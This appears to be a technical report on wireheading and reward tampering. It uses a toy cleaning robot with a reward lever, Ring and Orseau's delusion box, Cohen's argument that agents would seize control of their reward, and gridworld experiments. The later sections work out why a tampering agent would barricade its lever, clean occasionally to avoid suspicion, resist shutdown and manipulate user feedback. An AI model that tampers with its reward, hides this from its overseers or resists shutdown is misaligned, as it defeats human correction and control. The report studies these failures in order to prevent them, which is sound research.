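# Wireheading and reward tampering in minimal models: agents that can observe and change their own reward

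## What a reward channel is, and what counts as tampering with it

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. The reward is a number produced by a rule, which a designer tries to choose so that an agent with a high total will also have done some job, such as keeping a floor clean or winning at chess. Sometimes the agent can also reach the machinery that produces the number. In wireheading, the agent raises its reward by acting on this machinery rather than by doing the job.

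The word comes from science fiction. Larry Niven used it in a 1969 novella for people who run a current through the pleasure centre of their own brains. The Jargon File, a dictionary of hackers' slang, gives much the same derivation in its entry for *wirehead*, qualified with "probably". Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, trace it further back, to experiments of the 1950s in which rats compulsively stimulated their own brains through electrodes.

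### The basic model

As an example, a cleaning robot works in a flat that never runs out of dirt. At each time step, the robot is in some *state*, which includes its own position and the location of the dirt. It takes an *action*, receives a reward, and the world moves to a new state. Researchers call this a Markov decision process, or MDP. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, so the state has to contain everything about the past that affects the future.

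This robot can clean, which gives it an observed reward of 0.6 per step, or press a lever wired to its own reward counter, which gives it an observed reward of 1 per step but removes no dirt.

A *policy* is a rule, possibly a random one, by which the agent picks its actions. "Always clean" is a policy, and so is "press the lever one time in ten". Comparing policies requires a way to add up rewards over time. Usually each reward is multiplied by a *discount factor*, a number γ between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay. A reward of r at every step forever then adds up to r + γr + γ²r + … = r/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9, cleaning forever is worth 0.6/0.1 = 6 and pressing the lever forever is worth 1/0.1 = 10. Some authors do not discount. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) sum the rewards over a fixed number of steps, which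 also keeps the total finite.

An agent that looks past the next reward needs a *value function*, which estimates the discounted reward that will follow from a state, or from an action in a state. If the robot will clean at every later step, cleaning now is worth 0.6 + 0.9 × 6 = 6, and pressing the lever once now is worth 1 + 0.9 × 6 = 6.4. A trip to the charger brings no immediate reward but may have a high value, because a full battery lets the robot do a lot of cleaning. A robot that learns starts without these figures and has to estimate them from the rewards it receives. If it learns only by trial and error, it finds out about the lever by pressing it.

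Textbooks place the computation of reward outside the agent, even if the chip that does it sits inside the robot's casing, because the reward defines the task and the agent must not be able to change it at will. On this convention, the boundary between agent and environment marks the limit of the agent's control, though the agent may know a lot about what lies beyond it. The lever breaks the convention because one of the robot's ordinary actions sets the reward counter, which is still nominally outside the agent.

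### Intended, implemented and observed reward

The *reward channel* is the chain of parts that connects the dirt to the number. A camera photographs the floor before and after each step. A program compares the pictures and outputs a number for how much dirt has gone. A wire carries this output to the counter, which the learning algorithm reads.

The standard MDP can't represent a fault between the task and the reward the agent receives, because it assumes that the designer can assign rewards to states so that maximizing total reward completes the task. Everitt and colleagues drop this assumption and distinguish three things. The *intended reward* is what the designer would give if somebody measured the task correctly. The *implemented reward function* is the program or circuit that turns information about the world into a number. The *observed reward* is the number that reaches the agent.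 They write the reward at time t as R(S_t; Θ), where S_t is the state and Θ is a parameter that determines what is rewarded. In their running example, an agent pushes stones around a grid, and its reward is the number of diamonds in a goal area minus the number of rocks there. A different Θ could reward the rocks. The intended function has a single value of Θ, but the implemented function has its own value at each time step, because something may change it over time.

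In the flat, the three rewards agree as long as the robot cleans. Other behaviour pulls them apart in different places (the figures beyond 0.6 for cleaning and 1 for the lever are only illustrations):

| What the robot does in one step | Intended reward | Output of the reward program | Observed reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cleans | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Sweeps dirt under the rug | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
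| Plays the camera a film of vanishing dirt | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Presses the lever | 0 | 0 | 1 |

When the robot uses the rug, every part of the channel works as designed, but the rule is faulty because it treats "out of sight" as "clean". With the film, the program runs correctly on a false picture. With the lever, the program correctly outputs 0, but the counter still reads 1.

Africa and Ting give a formal test for these cases. In their model the agent's reward depends only on an observation o, which has probability O(o | s′, a), where a is the action and s′ is the resulting state. They call an action task-focused if it affects the observation only through the state, so that O(o | s′, a) = O(o | s′). In the flat, an action is task-focused if it makes no difference to the camera's reading once the position of all the dirt is held fixed. Cleaning meets this condition, and so does putting dirt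 under the rug, since dirt there looks the same to the camera however it got there. The film and the lever change the reading even when the dirt is held fixed, so they are *tamper actions*, which change the observed reward by acting on the channel and not by doing the task.

The test works only if "the state" excludes the reward channel. Everitt and colleagues allow the state to be as large as the whole physical universe. If it is, the lever and the counter are part of it, so every action affects reward through the state and no action fails the test. They instead define tampering with the reward function in terms of the designer's assumptions. A designer expects the implemented function to match the intended one if certain conditions hold, such as nobody rewriting the code. An agent tampers when it influences the function by making one of those conditions fail. Whether an action is tampering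 therefore depends partly on what the designer intended. If the lever is there so that the owner can praise the robot, the robot is tampering when it presses the lever, even though the same current flows when the owner presses it to give ordinary feedback.

### Observing a reward and modifying it

An agent that "observes" its reward may only receive the number, or it may also know how the number is produced. Everitt and colleagues describe two cases. In the first, the agent knows the reward function and needs only the current state to choose an action. In the second, the reward function is hidden, and the agent also bases its choices on earlier states, actions and rewards, because past rewards are evidence about the function.

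There is a weaker sense still, in which the learning algorithm uses the counter to adjust the policy after every step but the policy receives only the camera picture. The number then shapes everything the robot does, although the robot never uses the number to choose an action.

An agent's ability to modify its reward is separate from its knowledge of that reward. A robot might have the full text of its reward program in memory but be unable to open the panel that hides the lever controlling its reward. Another might have no model of its reward and back into the lever by accident. In the most extreme set-ups, the agent outputs its own reward, as when a language model grades its own answer and receives the grade as its reward.

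### Where authors draw the lines

The broadest category is *reward hacking*, which means getting high reward in any unintended way. DeepMind (2020) calls behaviour "specification gaming" when it meets the literal objective without achieving the outcome its author wanted, and compares it to a student copying another student's homework. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) gave what they describe as the first formal definition of reward hacking, in which optimizing an imperfect proxy for the reward leads to poor performance on the true reward. They call a proxy unhackable if raising its expected total can never lower the expected total of the true reward. The robot's counter fails this condition because switching from cleaning to the lever raises the proxy from 0.6 to 1 per step and lowers the true reward from 0.6 to 0. The definition applies however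 the agent raises the proxy, so it covers the rug as well as the lever.

Two video games illustrate the difference between reward hacking and wireheading. Laidlaw's *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking* describes an agent in a boat race that never finishes a lap and collects points by repeatedly crashing into the wall. This is reward hacking but not wireheading, because the score counter works correctly and the points are just a poor proxy for racing. Everitt and colleagues point to a bug in some versions of *Super Mario* that lets a player run arbitrary code by making certain sequences of moves. A capable agent could in principle use the bug to set its own score, which would be wireheading.

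The distinction matters in practice because the two problems need different fixes. Africa and Ting argue that ordinary reward hacking calls for a better specification, and wireheading for a design in which the agent does not control its reward signal and cannot gain control of it. In the robot example, a designer can change the program so that dirt under the rug counts against the robot, but changing the program does not help if the robot has a lever that bypasses it.

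Researchers define reward tampering and wireheading differently. Everitt and colleagues use "reward tampering" for improper influence on the reward process, exclude gaming an intact reward function, and note that others call similar problems wireheading. Africa and Ting count wireheading as a subset of reward hacking, but in the same passage they describe reward hacking as exploiting a function that measures what it was built to measure, which would exclude wireheading. The subset reading is the one that fits the rest of their paper. The forum post *Clarifying wireheading terminology* uses the narrowest definition. It distinguishes gaming the reward function, tampering with its inputs and tampering with the function itself, and reserves "wireheading" for direct interference with the signal that enters the learning algorithm. Its examples are setting the reward register in a machine and, in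 people, taking dopamine agonists, which are drugs that act on dopamine receptors. This definition covers the lever example but not the film.

In the rest of this report, reward hacking is the broad category, whether or not the agent interferes with the reward channel. Reward tampering refers to artificial agents and means changing the implemented reward function, its inputs, or the feedback that trains it. As in Everitt and colleagues' usage, it also includes overriding the function's output. Wireheading means raising one's own reward by acting on the channel instead of on what the reward was meant to track, and the term applies to animals, people and machines. The film and lever examples are therefore wireheading, but the rug example is not.

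Some cases will stay unclear however the definition is worded. Suppose the camera sees only part of the floor and the robot cleans only that part. If the camera sees only a doormat, it is natural to say that the robot is working on the measurement. If it sees everything except one corner, the robot is cleaning the flat and neglecting a corner. Africa and Ting's test counts both as working on the task.

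### Three separate questions

Much confusion about wireheading comes from treating three questions as one.

**Does tampering maximize reward?** The answer depends on the world and the channel. For the robot, the answer is yes, because 10 is more than 6. Everitt and colleagues mainly study this question. They say an agent has an *instrumental goal* to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event increases its observed reward, whatever goes on inside the agent. Arrows in their diagrams show what can influence what. If no path runs from the agent's decisions through an event to its reward, the agent has no instrumental goal to cause that event. A path doesn't guarantee such a goal, because the influence along it may be nil.

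Whether a learner comes to tamper with its reward can depend on its starting estimates. Suppose the robot starts with an estimate of 0 for both actions, always takes the action with the higher estimate, and happens to clean first. The estimate for cleaning rises while the estimate for the lever stays at 0, so the robot keeps cleaning forever, even though the lever would bring more reward. If both estimates start at 20 instead, with the same flat, lever and rewards, the first step of cleaning brings less than the robot estimated. The estimate for cleaning drops, and the robot turns to the lever. Everitt and colleagues see no reason in principle why an advanced learner could not find such exploits, given that humans can easily see them, but their claim is about what is possible, not what any particular learner will do.

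**Would a given agent choose it if asked in advance?** The answer depends on how the agent judges futures. One commenter on *Clarifying wireheading terminology* imagines a cleaning robot that rates its plans by how much trash it expects to remain afterwards. The robot could correctly predict that the lever will drive its counter to the maximum, yet decline to use it because the floor would stay dirty. Another commenter replies that this depends on the robot's value function, which could rate the tampered future highly.

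These questions can have different answers for the same machine. A robot that would refuse the lever if asked may still press it by accident, and if its learning algorithm strengthens whatever behavior came before a high count, it may end up pressing the lever all day. The post *2025 era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target* argues that prominent writers in 2022 forecast disaster by assuming that trained agents would optimize reward, as if this followed from the definition of reinforcement learning. It doesn't follow, because knowing that an algorithm trains an agent on reward only answers the question of what shaped the agent, and the second and third questions need separate evidence.

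### What a minimal model is good for

The robot and its lever are a toy model, small enough to work out entirely by hand. If a result changes, only a few assumptions can be responsible. For example, if the lever's reward drops from 1 to 0.5, tampering no longer maximizes reward. Changing the starting estimates, as in the two runs above, can change what the robot learns without changing the best policy. In a large trained system, a researcher would see only whether the machine tampered and would have to guess why.

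Everitt and colleagues list the assumptions that come with using an MDP: time steps are discrete, the state is well defined, the agent can freely choose its actions, and the rules governing how the state changes stay the same over time. They consider these assumptions roughly true of agents and the world. They don't think requiring finite sets of states and actions is very restrictive, because the sets can be very large. They also assume that the agent learns while acting in the same environment that computes its reward. Many systems instead gather data first and learn from it later. Everitt and colleagues expect many of their results to carry over to such systems in some form, but leave the details to others.

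Other omissions are specific to this toy model. Pressing the lever carries no penalty, the lever never breaks, no owner notices the dirty floor and switches the robot off, and no second robot shares the counter. Most importantly, the figures of 0.6 and 1 are assumed. The model can show what follows if a lever like this exists and yields more reward than the work, but finding out whether a real system has one, and how hard it is to find, requires observation.

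## When tampering brings the most reward, and what the agent does afterwards

For the robot in the flat, pressing the lever forever beats cleaning forever at any discount factor, since 1 per step is more than 0.6. Africa and Ting prove a more general result, their Lemma 1, for worlds with any number of states and actions. Rewards run from 0 to 1, and the lemma rests on three assumptions:

- Some tamper action has an expected observed reward of 1, whatever state the world is in afterwards.
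- No task-focused action has an expected observed reward above a bound r, and r is less than 1.
- The tamper action is available in every state.

An agent that tampers at every step collects 1/(1 − γ), and no policy can collect more, because no single reward exceeds 1. If the agent instead does honest work for one step and then acts as well as possible, it collects at most r on that step and at most γ/(1 − γ) afterwards. Tampering from the start yields 1 + γ/(1 − γ), which is greater by at least 1 − r.

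The robot gets 0.4 less reward from a step of cleaning than from a step of pressing the lever. If it cleans once and then presses forever, its total discounted reward falls from 10 to 9.6 with γ = 0.9, and from 100 to 99.6 with γ = 0.99. If it never presses the lever, it gets 0.4 less at every step, which lowers the total by 4 with γ = 0.9 and by 40 with γ = 0.99.

The discount factor does not affect the margin because the lever gives a reward of 1 tomorrow whether or not the robot cleans today. This result comes mostly from the assumption that the lever is always available, which rules out a flat battery, an owner who cuts the wire, and a lever in another room. The bound on honest reward also matters, because a robot that could earn 1 at every step by cleaning would have no reason to prefer the lever. On a bounded scale, the incentive to tamper is the gap between honest reward and the maximum,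 so it is largest for jobs that the agent does badly or that the reward function scores harshly.

### A lever that takes effort to reach

If the lever is instead in a locked cupboard, the robot needs k steps to reach it and earns nothing on the way, but can then press it forever. The lever rewards start k steps late, which reduces their value to γᵏ/(1 − γ). Cleaning forever is worth r/(1 − γ), so tampering is worth more only if γᵏ > r.

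With r = 0.6 and γ = 0.9, a trip of 4 steps is worth taking because it yields 6.56, compared with 6 for cleaning. A trip of 5 steps yields 5.90, so it is not worth taking. The longest trip worth taking rises to 50 steps at γ = 0.99 and 510 at γ = 0.999. A higher reward for cleaning lowers this limit. If cleaning brought 0.9 a step, the robot with γ = 0.99 would travel at most 10 steps.

If the trip is worth making, the robot should leave immediately. Cleaning for n steps first yields a weighted average of the value of cleaning forever and the value of leaving now, which can't exceed the larger of the two. A designer who adds a lock or a password in effect raises k. This may be enough to deter a short-sighted agent, but k has to be very large to deter a patient one.

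### The delusion box

The robot in these calculations knows where the lever is and what it does. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) consider an agent that must work out whether it can interfere with its own inputs. They base it on AIXI, a theoretical design by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. AIXI considers every computer program that could be producing its observations, gives shorter programs more weight, discards those that its observations contradict, and picks the action with the highest expected reward under the rest. No real computer could run AIXI, but Ring and Orseau find it useful for studying theoretical limits because it is sure to find the best strategy.

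The delusion box sits between the world and the agent. At each step the agent outputs an ordinary action, such as moving left, and a program for the box. The world receives only the ordinary action and produces an observation, which for a reward learner consists of a reward and some other information, such as a picture. The box runs the program on this observation and gives the agent the result. At the start the program just copies its input, so the agent sees the world as it is. But the agent can submit a program that leaves the picture alone and replaces the reward with 1.

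Let P be the probability that the agent gives to the existence of a box, and let r̄ be the mean reward it expects if it doesn't use one. If it uses the box, its expected reward per step is at least P × 1, even if the attempt brings nothing in worlds without a box. If it doesn't, its expected reward is at most P × r̄ + (1 − P) × 1, on the generous assumption that honest behaviour earns the maximum in every world without a box. Using the box is better whenever P > P × r̄ + 1 − P, which rearranges to

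P > 1/(2 − r̄).

For r̄ = 0.5 the threshold is 2/3, and for the cleaning robot's 0.6 it is about 71%.

Passing this threshold is sufficient, but the agent may have reason to use the box well before that, because both bounds overstate the value of honesty. Suppose cleaning earns a reward of 0.6 with or without a box, and a failed attempt earns nothing. The robot should then use the box once P exceeds 0.6. If a world without a box instead ignores the extra code and the robot cleans as usual, a failed attempt loses no reward, so any probability above zero is enough. This argument doesn't explain how the agent comes to suspect a box. Ring and Orseau assume that it has explored enough to make P as high as the argument requires. Whether real learners get that far is covered later.

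### Agents that pursue something other than reward

An agent with an aim other than reward might leave the box alone. Ring and Orseau examine three such agents, which differ from the reward learner only in what they count as success and how they weigh the future.

Their goal-seeking agent scores 1 only once, when its observations satisfy a goal, and each step of delay halves the value of that score. Suppose the goal is a series of pictures showing a flat becoming clean, the shortest convincing series takes 3 steps, and real cleaning takes 10. Faking the pictures is then worth at least P × 2⁻³ and cleaning at most 2⁻¹⁰, so the agent uses the box whenever P exceeds 2⁻⁷ (less than 1%).

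The prediction-seeking agent scores 1 whenever it correctly predicts its next observation. The box can produce an endless row of zeros, which is easier to predict than a real flat. Each wrong prediction rules out at least half, by weight, of the worlds the agent still considers possible. It needs fewer mistakes to learn that its world contains a box than to learn exactly which world it is in, so it discovers the box while the flat still surprises it, and then uses the box to block its view of the flat.

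Only the knowledge-seeking agent avoids constant use of the box. It tries to rule out as many possible worlds as it can by some future date, and an observation that it wrote itself can't tell it anything about the flat. It doesn't object to cheating, but has nothing to gain from it. Ring and Orseau argue this for a version of the agent that already knows its environment, and expect the learning version to behave similarly. They call their results "statements" backed by "arguments" because not all of them have rigorous proofs.

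They conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence, meaning a machine with broad, human-like competence. But such an agent would be poorly suited to a task like cleaning floors, because it would clean only when it could learn something by doing so. A separate section covers another approach, in which the agent judges tampering by its current goals.

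### Does a wireheaded agent become harmless?

Once the robot's reward is at the maximum, it seems to have nothing left to do. On this view, a wireheaded agent is a failed product but not a threat. It stays by its lever and stops cleaning, so the owner unplugs and replaces it.

Ring and Orseau point out a difference between the reward learner and a human drug user. The reward learner overwrites only its reward, so it can still reason and see the world. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to overwrite what they see, which blinds them. Ring and Orseau find these agents closer to the human case.

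An agent that can still see and plan will act if it has something to lose. The agents with the delusion box had nothing to lose, because nothing could damage them. Ring and Orseau then place the agent's code inside the world, where other things can rewrite it, and work out a special case in which the code is either the original or a "simpleton" that always takes the same action and makes the box output 0. The original agent can keep its reward at 1 while still receiving true information about the world. Under these conditions, the best possible reward learner receives 1 exactly when its code is intact. An agent whose only aim was to preserve its code would score 1 at the same times, so the two have the same preferences and behave the same way.

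The equivalence depends on a set-up in which the agent loses all its reward if its code changes and already knows how its world works. Ring and Orseau consider it reasonable to assume that learners would approach the same behaviour, but they don't prove it. They also show that a survival agent may stop exploring. Once it thinks an action is likely enough to get its code deleted, it never tries that action again, even if the action has since become safe. In other situations, an agent has to act to survive. A goal-seeking agent that is about to blind itself might first look for a safe state, which Ring and Orseau suggest it could reach by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating.

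A small calculation gives an idea of how much the robot gains by protecting its access to the lever. Suppose that at every step there is a probability q that the owner discovers the lever and switches the robot off for good. Pressing then has the value V = 1 + γ(1 − q)V, so V = 1/(1 − γ(1 − q)). With γ = 0.99 and q = 1%, V is about 50. If the robot can reduce q to 0.1%, for instance by blocking the door, V rises to about 91. It is worth spending up to 29 steps on building the barricade, even if building brings no reward and the risk stays at 1% until it is finished.

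The barricade is worth less to the robot if the owner responds to discovery by disconnecting the lever and leaving the robot on, because the robot can then go back to cleaning for 0.6 a step. The lever plus this fallback is worth about 80 at a risk of 1% and about 96 at 0.1%, so the barricade adds 16, compared with 41 when the owner switches the robot off. In this model, the robot therefore has more reason to resist being switched off than to resist a repair.

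Apart from the barricade, the robot could protect itself by cleaning now and then, since the dirty floor makes the owner suspicious. It would then look like a rather slow cleaner. If cleaning on one step in ten were enough to bring the risk down to 0.1%, its mean reward would fall only to 0.96, and the value of its position would be about 87, well above the 50 it gets by pressing all the time.

### From a protected lever to a contest with people

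In *Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward* (2022), Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne argue that a sufficiently advanced agent would take control of its reward and then compete with people for the resources to keep it secure. In an article for The Decoder, they say that deploying such an agent is probably incompatible with human survival.

The thought experiment sets aside the problem of measuring what people want by assuming a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1, truthfully reporting how good the state of the world is. A camera films the display, software reads the digits, and the agent receives the number as reward. In the Hear This Idea podcast episode *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen explains that two hypotheses fit everything the agent has observed. On the "distal" model, reward equals the number on the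 box. On the "proximal" model, it equals the number the camera sees. The agent can test them by holding a piece of paper with a different number in front of the lens. The reward then matches the number on the paper, so the agent rejects the distal model.

Cohen goes through six assumptions behind the argument in a forum post, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*:

1. The agent forms hypotheses about how its environment works at least as well as a person does.
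2. It understands the costs and benefits of learning, and plans rationally when it is uncertain.
3. It has no strong built-in bias against the proximal model.
4. It can test the two models against each other cheaply.
5. If no theoretical argument rules out an achievement, an agent with a rich enough set of actions can probably manage it.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent can beat a weaker one in a game, if winning is possible.

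Assumptions 1 to 4 support the claim that the agent would use the piece of paper, and the last two concern the people who would try to stop it.

The robot shows why it matters that a test can be short. Suppose it gives probability P to the idea that an unfamiliar switch will max out its counter. Trying the switch takes one step. If the idea is right, the robot gains 0.4 at every step from now on, and if it is wrong, the robot loses 0.6 once. Trying the switch raises expected reward if P × 0.4/(1 − γ) is greater than (1 − P) × 0.6. At γ = 0.99, a probability of 1.5% is enough, so the robot can have reason to test the proximal model even if it thinks the model is probably false.

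Cohen accepts that some of the assumptions can fail. He has designed a pessimistic agent that violates assumption 2. An agent that has only ever played chess would probably violate assumption 3, because "reward comes from winning" is a far simpler hypothesis than one that includes the Earth, a computer and a memory cell. Cohen expects this bias toward the simpler hypothesis to be smaller in agents that must model cameras and computers anyway to do their jobs.

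A deeper objection to Assumption 1 is that a trained agent need not be trying to get reward at all. Cohen replies with the example of an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games, fifty times each. To do well, it has to use the score as evidence of what it should be doing, which he says amounts to pursuing reward. The example shows that some tasks require an agent to work out where reward comes from. It gives weaker support to the claim that the agent would use the same strategy in a job it already understands, because an agent can know how its reward arises and still use that knowledge for some other end. Cohen thinks a capable agent would at least try the strategy elsewhere and find that it works. In the post, he puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 39% or more, using estimates he calls optimistic. Those estimates are his personal judgements about how often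 the assumptions will hold and whether people will prevent such agents.

The interviewers press Cohen on why the agent would act on the wider world, since altering its own memory should be easier than seizing power. He answers that altering its memory alone is a poor plan because people would notice and shut the machine down, perhaps the next day. A plan that maximizes long-term reward therefore has to secure the machine as well. In *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, a University of Oxford article about the paper, Cohen responds to the objection that such an agent is no "big deal". He says it can always use more energy to make its sensors safer, and always will, even if only to guard against the remote chance of a comet.

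The robot's figures partly support this claim. Reducing the risk from 1% to 0.1% adds 41 to the value of the lever, reducing it to 0.01% adds another 8, and removing it altogether adds 1 more. Whether an agent pursues such small gains depends on what it gives up for them. A robot that must stand at the lever loses reward whenever it leaves to reinforce a door, but one that has taped the lever down loses none, so even a tiny reduction in risk is worth pursuing. Cohen makes the related point that people feel spending energy is bad, but a reward maximizer has no such aversion unless somebody builds one in.

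So wireheaded agents are not harmless in general, though they can be in particular cases, such as when they are too weak to take control. Cohen doubts that his argument applies to such agents, because people would switch off an agent that did something visibly bad, making such behaviour a poor way to get long-term reward. The robot that cleans one step in ten would avoid attention, so its good behaviour would be weak evidence that it had left the lever alone.

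The zero point of the reward scale also affects whether the agent avoids death. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) analyses agents like AIXI for which death has the same value as a reward of 0 forever. If rewards run from 0 to 1, death is the worst possible outcome. Subtracting 1 from every reward, so that they run from −1 to 0, preserves the ranking of policies that keep the agent alive. But death still has a value of 0, which is now the best the agent can achieve. On that scale the lever brings 0 per step and cleaning brings −0.4. A robot at its lever would be indifferent to being unplugged, and a robot that found the plug before the lever would have good reason to unplug itself. A designer can remove this effect by giving death an explicit value.

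### What a short horizon changes

Lemma 1 holds even at γ = 0, where the agent cares only about the next reward, so short-sightedness doesn't stop the robot from pressing a lever already under its hand. It does affect how far the robot will go to reach a lever, how readily it will test an unfamiliar switch, and what it will do to keep the lever afterwards. The table uses the same figures as before, with cleaning at 0.6 and a lever whose loss ends all reward.

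| Discount factor | Longest trip to the lever worth taking | Probability above which a one-step test pays | Value of the lever at 1% risk and at 0.1% | Unrewarded steps worth spending on that protection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0 steps | 43% | 1.98 and 2.00 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 4 steps | 13% | 9.2 and 9.9 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 50 steps | 1.5% | 50 and 91 | 29 |
| 0.999 | 510 steps | 0.15% | 91 and 500 | 154 |

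At γ = 0.9 the robot will still walk 4 steps to the lever, but it won't take even one unrewarded step to guard it. This makes it close to the inert addict that the harmless view describes. On Hear This Idea, Cohen makes the same point about assumption 4, saying that experiments take up a larger fraction of the time that a short-sighted agent cares about.

Agents that plan only a short way ahead are less useful. A robot that looks only one step ahead, for example, never goes to its charger. Cohen expects many developers to want agents that plan over the long term for this reason. But the foresight that would send the robot to its charger also makes a barricade worth building.

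Dividing time into episodes is a compromise. In *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2019), the agent adds up only the rewards from the m steps of the current episode, but it can plan within the episode without restriction. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021) describes an agent that learns to collect reward at least as well as a human mentor while consulting the mentor less and less. Under a further assumption, which the paper examines with experiments, the agent eventually learns that interfering with the outside world can't affect its reward, so it has no incentive to interfere.

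This is true only if the agent is isolated from the outside world. Cohen's post describes sealing the agent in a room with a human operator for an episode, with tripwires that end the episode if anything threatens the seal. He thinks it might then be possible to show that the agent can't intervene in the provision of its reward, though he calls the arrangement an ordeal to set up and doesn't expect it to become common without regulation. The room would also have to contain no means of tampering with the reward. The argument behind Lemma 1 applies to an episode of any length, so an agent that found such a means would use it until the episode ended.

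## Where along the channel an agent can intervene

A sealed room removes the incentive to tamper only if nothing inside it gives the agent access to its own reward, so a designer has to check the whole channel. The channel in the flat includes a camera, a program and a counter, and many channels also include a person whose feedback trains or corrects the program. An agent can interfere with the information the reward function receives, the function itself, the human feedback, or the final number.

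### Four points of attack

To falsify the input to its reward program, an agent needs some control over a sensor or what is in front of it. It has to know which inputs score well, but it doesn't need access to the program itself. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that finds a bug in its GPS receiver, makes itself appear to be at its destination, and stops driving. In their definition, an agent tampers with the input when it changes how the input depends on task-relevant features, such as the position of the dirt, beyond the range that the designer intended. Playing a film to the camera is therefore tampering, while turning the camera is not. The definition has to refer to the task because a camera with a picture taped over its lens still works as a camera.

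If an agent shares a sensor with the reward function, tampering with that sensor also changes what the agent sees. A robot that tampers with the camera it steers by can no longer see the real floor. This gives it a reason to leave the camera alone, which it would not have if it steered by a separate camera.

Changing the reward function requires write access to its code or parameters and some idea of which change raises its output. The agent still perceives the world accurately, but the same events now bring different rewards. For example, a robot that has edited its program to reward dirt still sees the dirt correctly. This tampering is also harder to penalize. A reward function that takes in the agent's whole history can, in principle, give no reward to a robot that once covered the lens. But Everitt and colleagues point out that the original function can't penalize the agent once a new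 function has replaced it.

To tamper with feedback, an agent must influence a person or the messages that person sends. It might forge an update to its reward function, or avoid receiving a real one. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato et al., 2020) describes a personal assistant that learns from its user's ratings. If it gets the user hooked on games, the user's preferences become easier to predict and satisfy, and the ratings go up. A high rating doesn't show whether the assistant has served the user better or made the user easier to please, so the assistant treats both as success.

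An agent that attacks the final signal only has to reach one wire or memory cell and know that a higher number is better. The camera and the program still run, but the number no longer depends on them. Once the robot has taped its lever down, for example, every action brings the same reward.

### Rocks and diamonds

Everitt, Hutter, Kumar and Krakovna put several of these attacks into the gridworld where an agent pushes stones into a goal area. In the version with a changeable reward function, the observed reward at time t is

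R_t = Θ_diamond,t × (diamonds in the goal area) + Θ_rock,t × (rocks in the goal area).

Each parameter Θ is either +1 or −1. The grid contains one diamond, two rocks and a square for each Θ, and the agent flips the sign of a Θ by stepping on its square. Another square represents the user, and visiting it sets the parameters to their intended values, +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks. They start with the opposite values, so the program initially rewards rocks. The designer relies on the agent to visit the user's square and stay off the parameter squares.

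The following count assumes that the agent can get every stone it wants into the goal area.

| What the agent does | Θ_diamond | Θ_rock | Observed reward per step | Intended reward per step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Visits the user and delivers the diamond | +1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Avoids the user and delivers both rocks | −1 | +1 | 2 | −2 |
| Avoids the user, flips Θ_diamond and delivers all three stones | +1 | +1 | 3 | −1 |

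An agent that avoids the user and delivers the rocks tampers with the feedback by dodging a correction, without changing the parameters. Flipping Θ_diamond and fetching the diamond as well brings 1 more per step, but takes time. If this detour delays all deliveries by d steps, and n steps would be left after delivering the rocks alone, the agent gets 2n without the detour and 3(n − d) with it. The detour gives more reward if n is greater than 3d, so a delay of 10 steps is worthwhile if n is greater than 30. With enough time, the optimal standard agent sets both parameters to +1 and collects everything.

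Everitt, Kumar and Hutter report in *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering* that a standard reinforcement learner also quickly found this kind of strategy in an earlier version of the game. In that version, movable words set the rules, an idea borrowed from the puzzle game *Baba Is You*, and pushing one word made rocks count for reward instead of diamonds. The learner collected more reward than an agent that judged its plans by the current rules, a design covered in the next section, but was much worse at gathering diamonds.

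In a third version, the agent cannot change the reward function, but it can change the function's input. The agent observes only four squares near it, and the reward function receives the same view. The reward is the number of diamonds this view shows in the goal area. Special squares add a fake diamond or a fake rock to the view, and the fakes move with the agent. Adding a fifth fake makes them all disappear, so the agent gets the most reward by filling its view with four fake diamonds and then walking to the goal area.

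### How to read a causal influence diagram

A causal influence diagram shows which parts of a decision problem can affect which others. Squares stand for the agent's decisions, diamonds for its rewards and circles for everything else. A solid arrow means one thing may affect another. A dotted arrow into a decision marks information the agent has when it decides. The diagram omits the model's probabilities, which specify how strongly each thing depends on the things with arrows into it.

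For rocks and diamonds, let A₁ be the first action, S₂ the resulting positions of the agent and the stones, Θ₂ the resulting reward parameters and R₂ the next reward. Two routes lead from the action to that reward:

- A₁ → S₂ → R₂, where the agent earns reward by moving stones.
- A₁ → Θ₂ → R₂, where the agent earns reward by changing what counts.

An agent can have an incentive to change a variable only if the arrows lead from a decision through that variable to a reward. If the designer puts the parameters Θ permanently out of reach, the arrows from the agent's actions and position into Θ disappear. No such path then passes through Θ, so the agent has no incentive to change it, whatever the probabilities are.

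Finding a route in the diagram doesn't prove that the agent has an incentive to use it, since the influence along it may be zero or useless. If the reward function already gives the maximum in every state, for example, the agent gains nothing by changing it, although the diagram still contains the route through Θ₂. This is why Everitt and colleagues use diagrams only to rule incentives out. Even then, the result depends on which arrows the designer left out. If the agent can talk the user into changing the parameters, a diagram without that route can't rule out an incentive to do so.

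The diagrams also imply that if every route from an item to the rewards passes through the agent's own later decisions, the agent can gain from influencing that item only by making it more informative. Suppose the robot has a camera that it uses only for steering. The picture affects reward only through the robot's later movements, so the robot has a reason to wipe the lens but no reason to cover it.

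### The simplest running demonstrations

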